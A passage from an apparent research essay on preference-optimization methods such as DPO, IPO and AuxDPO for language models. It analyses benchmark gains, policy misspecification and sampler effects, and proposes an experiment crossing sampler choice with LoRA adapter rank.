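| Qwen3 0.6B, MMLU-Pro | 53.12 | 61.78 | 11.34 | 22.22 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, RewardBench V2 | 55.10 | 65.31 | −8.16 | 18.36 |

AuxDPO improves on DPO in all 12 settings, and also on DPOP. IPO beats it on MMLU-Pro for the 1B model after training on UltraFeedback, by 14.58 to 12.52. On the two smaller models, IPO does better than DPO in four of eight settings and worse in the other four, so a squared loss on its own brings no consistent advantage here. (IPO's labels are the same for every win, so this isn't a test of fitting reward differences.)

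For the 8B model, Gopalan and colleagues also score the answers the model generates on MMLU-Pro. The starting model gets 25.37% right. After training on UltraFeedback, accuracy is 27.06% for DPO, 31.73% for IPO, 32.64% for DPOP and 39.26% for AuxDPO. DPO makes the model worse in five of the ten subjects listed, including history, where accuracy falls from 38.06% to 32.55%. AuxDPO improves accuracy in all ten, including biology, where it rises from 55.93% to 75.07%. The biology gain is surprisingly large for training on general chat comparisons, and some of it may come from better use of what the model already knew, such as answering in the expected format.

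None of these numbers measures misspecification. A model can score better because the auxiliary variables absorb reward that the policy cannot represent, which is the intended mechanism, or because they weaken the fit to individual pairs and so reduce overfitting. The second could happen because DPO's gradient on a pair is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the quantity inside the logistic function. At the start of training, $m=0$ and the factor is 0.5. If $\delta_w-\delta_l$ raises $m$ to 1, the factor falls to 0.27, so the pair has about half its initial influence on the policy.

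A sweep over $\lambda$ gives some evidence that the penalty itself matters. For the 1B model on MMLU-Pro, with training on the same data, AuxDPO's gain is 44.62% at $\lambda=10$, 45.83% at 1, 42.21% at 0.1 and 39.27% at 0.01, compared with 39.58% for DPO. If the benefit came only from loosening the fit, a weaker penalty should not remove it so completely. However, the main results use the $\lambda$ that scored best on the benchmarks, which gives AuxDPO a slight advantage because an extra setting to tune provides more chances to do well.

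The most relevant experiment varies the capacity of the policy class. Gopalan and colleagues train the last 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of a model's blocks, with 20 random seeds for each setting. They also train two much smaller classes on the same data. One changes only the last block, and the other uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a pair of thin matrices beside a weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-4 adapter has 32,768 weights instead of 16.8 million.

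In the reported experiments, accuracy tends to rise with the share of trainable weights, with little further gain beyond 75%, and AuxDPO does significantly better than DPO in the two smallest classes. If misspecification explains AuxDPO's advantage, the advantage should appear in these classes and shrink as capacity grows. Yet AuxDPO is still well ahead when every weight is trainable. Perhaps the policy class is still badly misspecified under full fine-tuning. It seems at least as likely that some of the benefit has another cause, since a model with billions of weights should be able to fit a few thousand training pairs almost exactly.

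### What changes along with the sampler

Changing the source of the response pairs usually changes more than the weighting of the errors. The other changes can make two samplers give different results even when the policy class contains the target, in which case the optimum shouldn't depend on the sampler.

Step size is the easiest factor to overlook. In the realizable version of the three-response class, the rewards are 1, −1 and 0 and the target is $\theta=1$. Starting from $\theta=0$, ten gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.1 bring $\theta$ to 0.96 with an even sampler, but only to 0.18 with a sampler that draws A 98% of the time and the others 1% each. Both runs would eventually reach 1, but comparing them after ten steps would suggest that the sampler determines the policy. Li and Khashabi train every method for one epoch (one pass through the data), which keeps the amount of data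 equal but doesn't make the runs equally close to convergence.

The choice of response pairs also affects coverage. UltraFeedback's pool of models can produce responses that the starting model would almost never write. Pairs sampled from the starting model provide little information about those responses, and a larger policy class wouldn't fix this.

The quality of the labels also depends on where the responses come from. A reward model may score one model's writing more accurately than another's, and picking the response with the highest of several noisy scores favours responses that were scored too high. In Li and Khashabi's experiments, one model scores the training responses and a different judge decides the win rate. If the two agree more often on UltraFeedback's responses than on the starting model's, the source will appear to matter even if the fit is perfect. Sun and colleagues avoid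 this disagreement by using the same reward model for labelling and evaluation.

An on-policy run generates new pairs from the current policy during training, while the run it is compared with usually reuses a fixed dataset. The on-policy run may do better because it sees each response only once. A fair comparison would also draw new responses from the fixed sampler at every step.

A win rate also has no KL penalty, so it can favour a sampler that overshoots the best policy, as best-versus-worst pairs did in the three-response case.

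### An experiment that crosses sampler and capacity

None of the experiments above varies both the sampler and the size of the policy class under a squared loss. Varying both would directly test the role of misspecification, which should make the sampler's effect depend on the size of the policy class.

One fixed reward model should both label the pairs and evaluate the policies. The reference, $\beta$ and the prompts should stay the same throughout. A reasonable set of samplers would be independent draws from the reference, best-versus-worst pairs from the reference, responses from a pool of other models, and on-policy pairs. The experiment would train LoRA adapters of rank 1, 4, 16 and 64, along with the full model, on pairs from each sampler. That makes 20 combinations, or 60 runs with three seeds each.

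Every run should use new responses at each step and continue until the loss on further new responses stops falling. Otherwise a large adapter could memorize its training pairs, and the comparison would measure overfitting. The learning rate should be tuned separately for each combination. A rank-4 adapter can represent everything a rank-1 adapter can if both modify the same matrices, so for a fixed sampler the lowest achievable loss cannot increase with rank. If the measured loss does increase, the higher-rank run hasn't converged.

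The main measurement is the variance of the residual for each trained policy under each sampler, including samplers not used to train it. This variance can be estimated without $Z(x)$ by sampling several new responses to a prompt, computing the reward minus $\beta$ times the log-probability ratio for each, and taking the variance of those values. On the training prompts it measures the fit, and on new prompts it shows how well the fit generalizes. The KL-regularized return can be estimated by averaging the reward minus $\beta$ times the log-probability ratio over responses drawn from the trained policy.

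The misspecified three-response class, with rewards of 1, 2 and 0 and $\beta=1$, shows the pattern to look for. The skewed sampler draws A and C 47.5% of the time each, and B 5% of the time.

| Pairs used in training | Residual variance, even sampler | Residual variance, skewed sampler | KL-regularized return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even sampler | 0.50 | 0.56 | 1.121 |
| Skewed sampler | 1.02 | 0.29 | 0.853 |

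Each policy has the lower error under the sampler used to train it. The policy trained with the skewed sampler has the lowest error in the table but the worse return, so a developer who monitored only the training loss would pick the wrong policy. Adding the second weight to the class reduces all four variances to zero and gives both policies a return of 1.309.

If misspecification causes the differences between samplers in language models, the residuals should show the same pattern at low adapter ranks, and the policies should converge to one another as the rank rises. More data and longer training shouldn't remove the differences at a fixed rank. On-policy pairs should give the highest return at every rank, unless training stops at a local optimum, and their advantage should be largest at the lowest ranks.

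Other causes predict something else:

| Cause of the differences | Effect of a larger adapter | What would remove the differences |
|---|---|---|
| Missing coverage | Little or none | Adding some of the missing responses |
| Incomplete training | No fixed direction | More steps or a better learning rate |
| Too little data | Differences may grow | More responses and prompts |
| Reward-model error | Little or none | Evaluating with the training reward |

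Missing coverage is the hardest to tell apart from misspecification when only one adapter size is tested. Suppose the sampler in the three-response case never draws B. Training gives $\theta=1$ and a residual variance of zero under that sampler, but a variance of 2 under the even sampler. If training starts from the reference, adding the second weight changes neither variance, because nothing in the data would move that weight. In a language model, extra weights might improve or worsen the fit on the missing responses, but no amount of capacity guarantees a good one.

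Repeating the experiment at a second value of $\beta$ would test a more specific prediction. At large $\beta$, the fits from independent reference draws and from on-policy pairs should differ by order $1/\beta^2$, whereas a different fixed sampler generally leaves a difference of order $1/\beta$. In the three-response case, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 10 shrinks the gap in $\theta$ between reference-sampled and on-policy pairs from 0.495 to about 0.003, but shrinks the gap between the even and the skewed sampler only from 0.88 to 0.088. If both gaps shrank at the same rate in a language model, even at large $\beta$, the cause would probably be something other than the weighting of errors.
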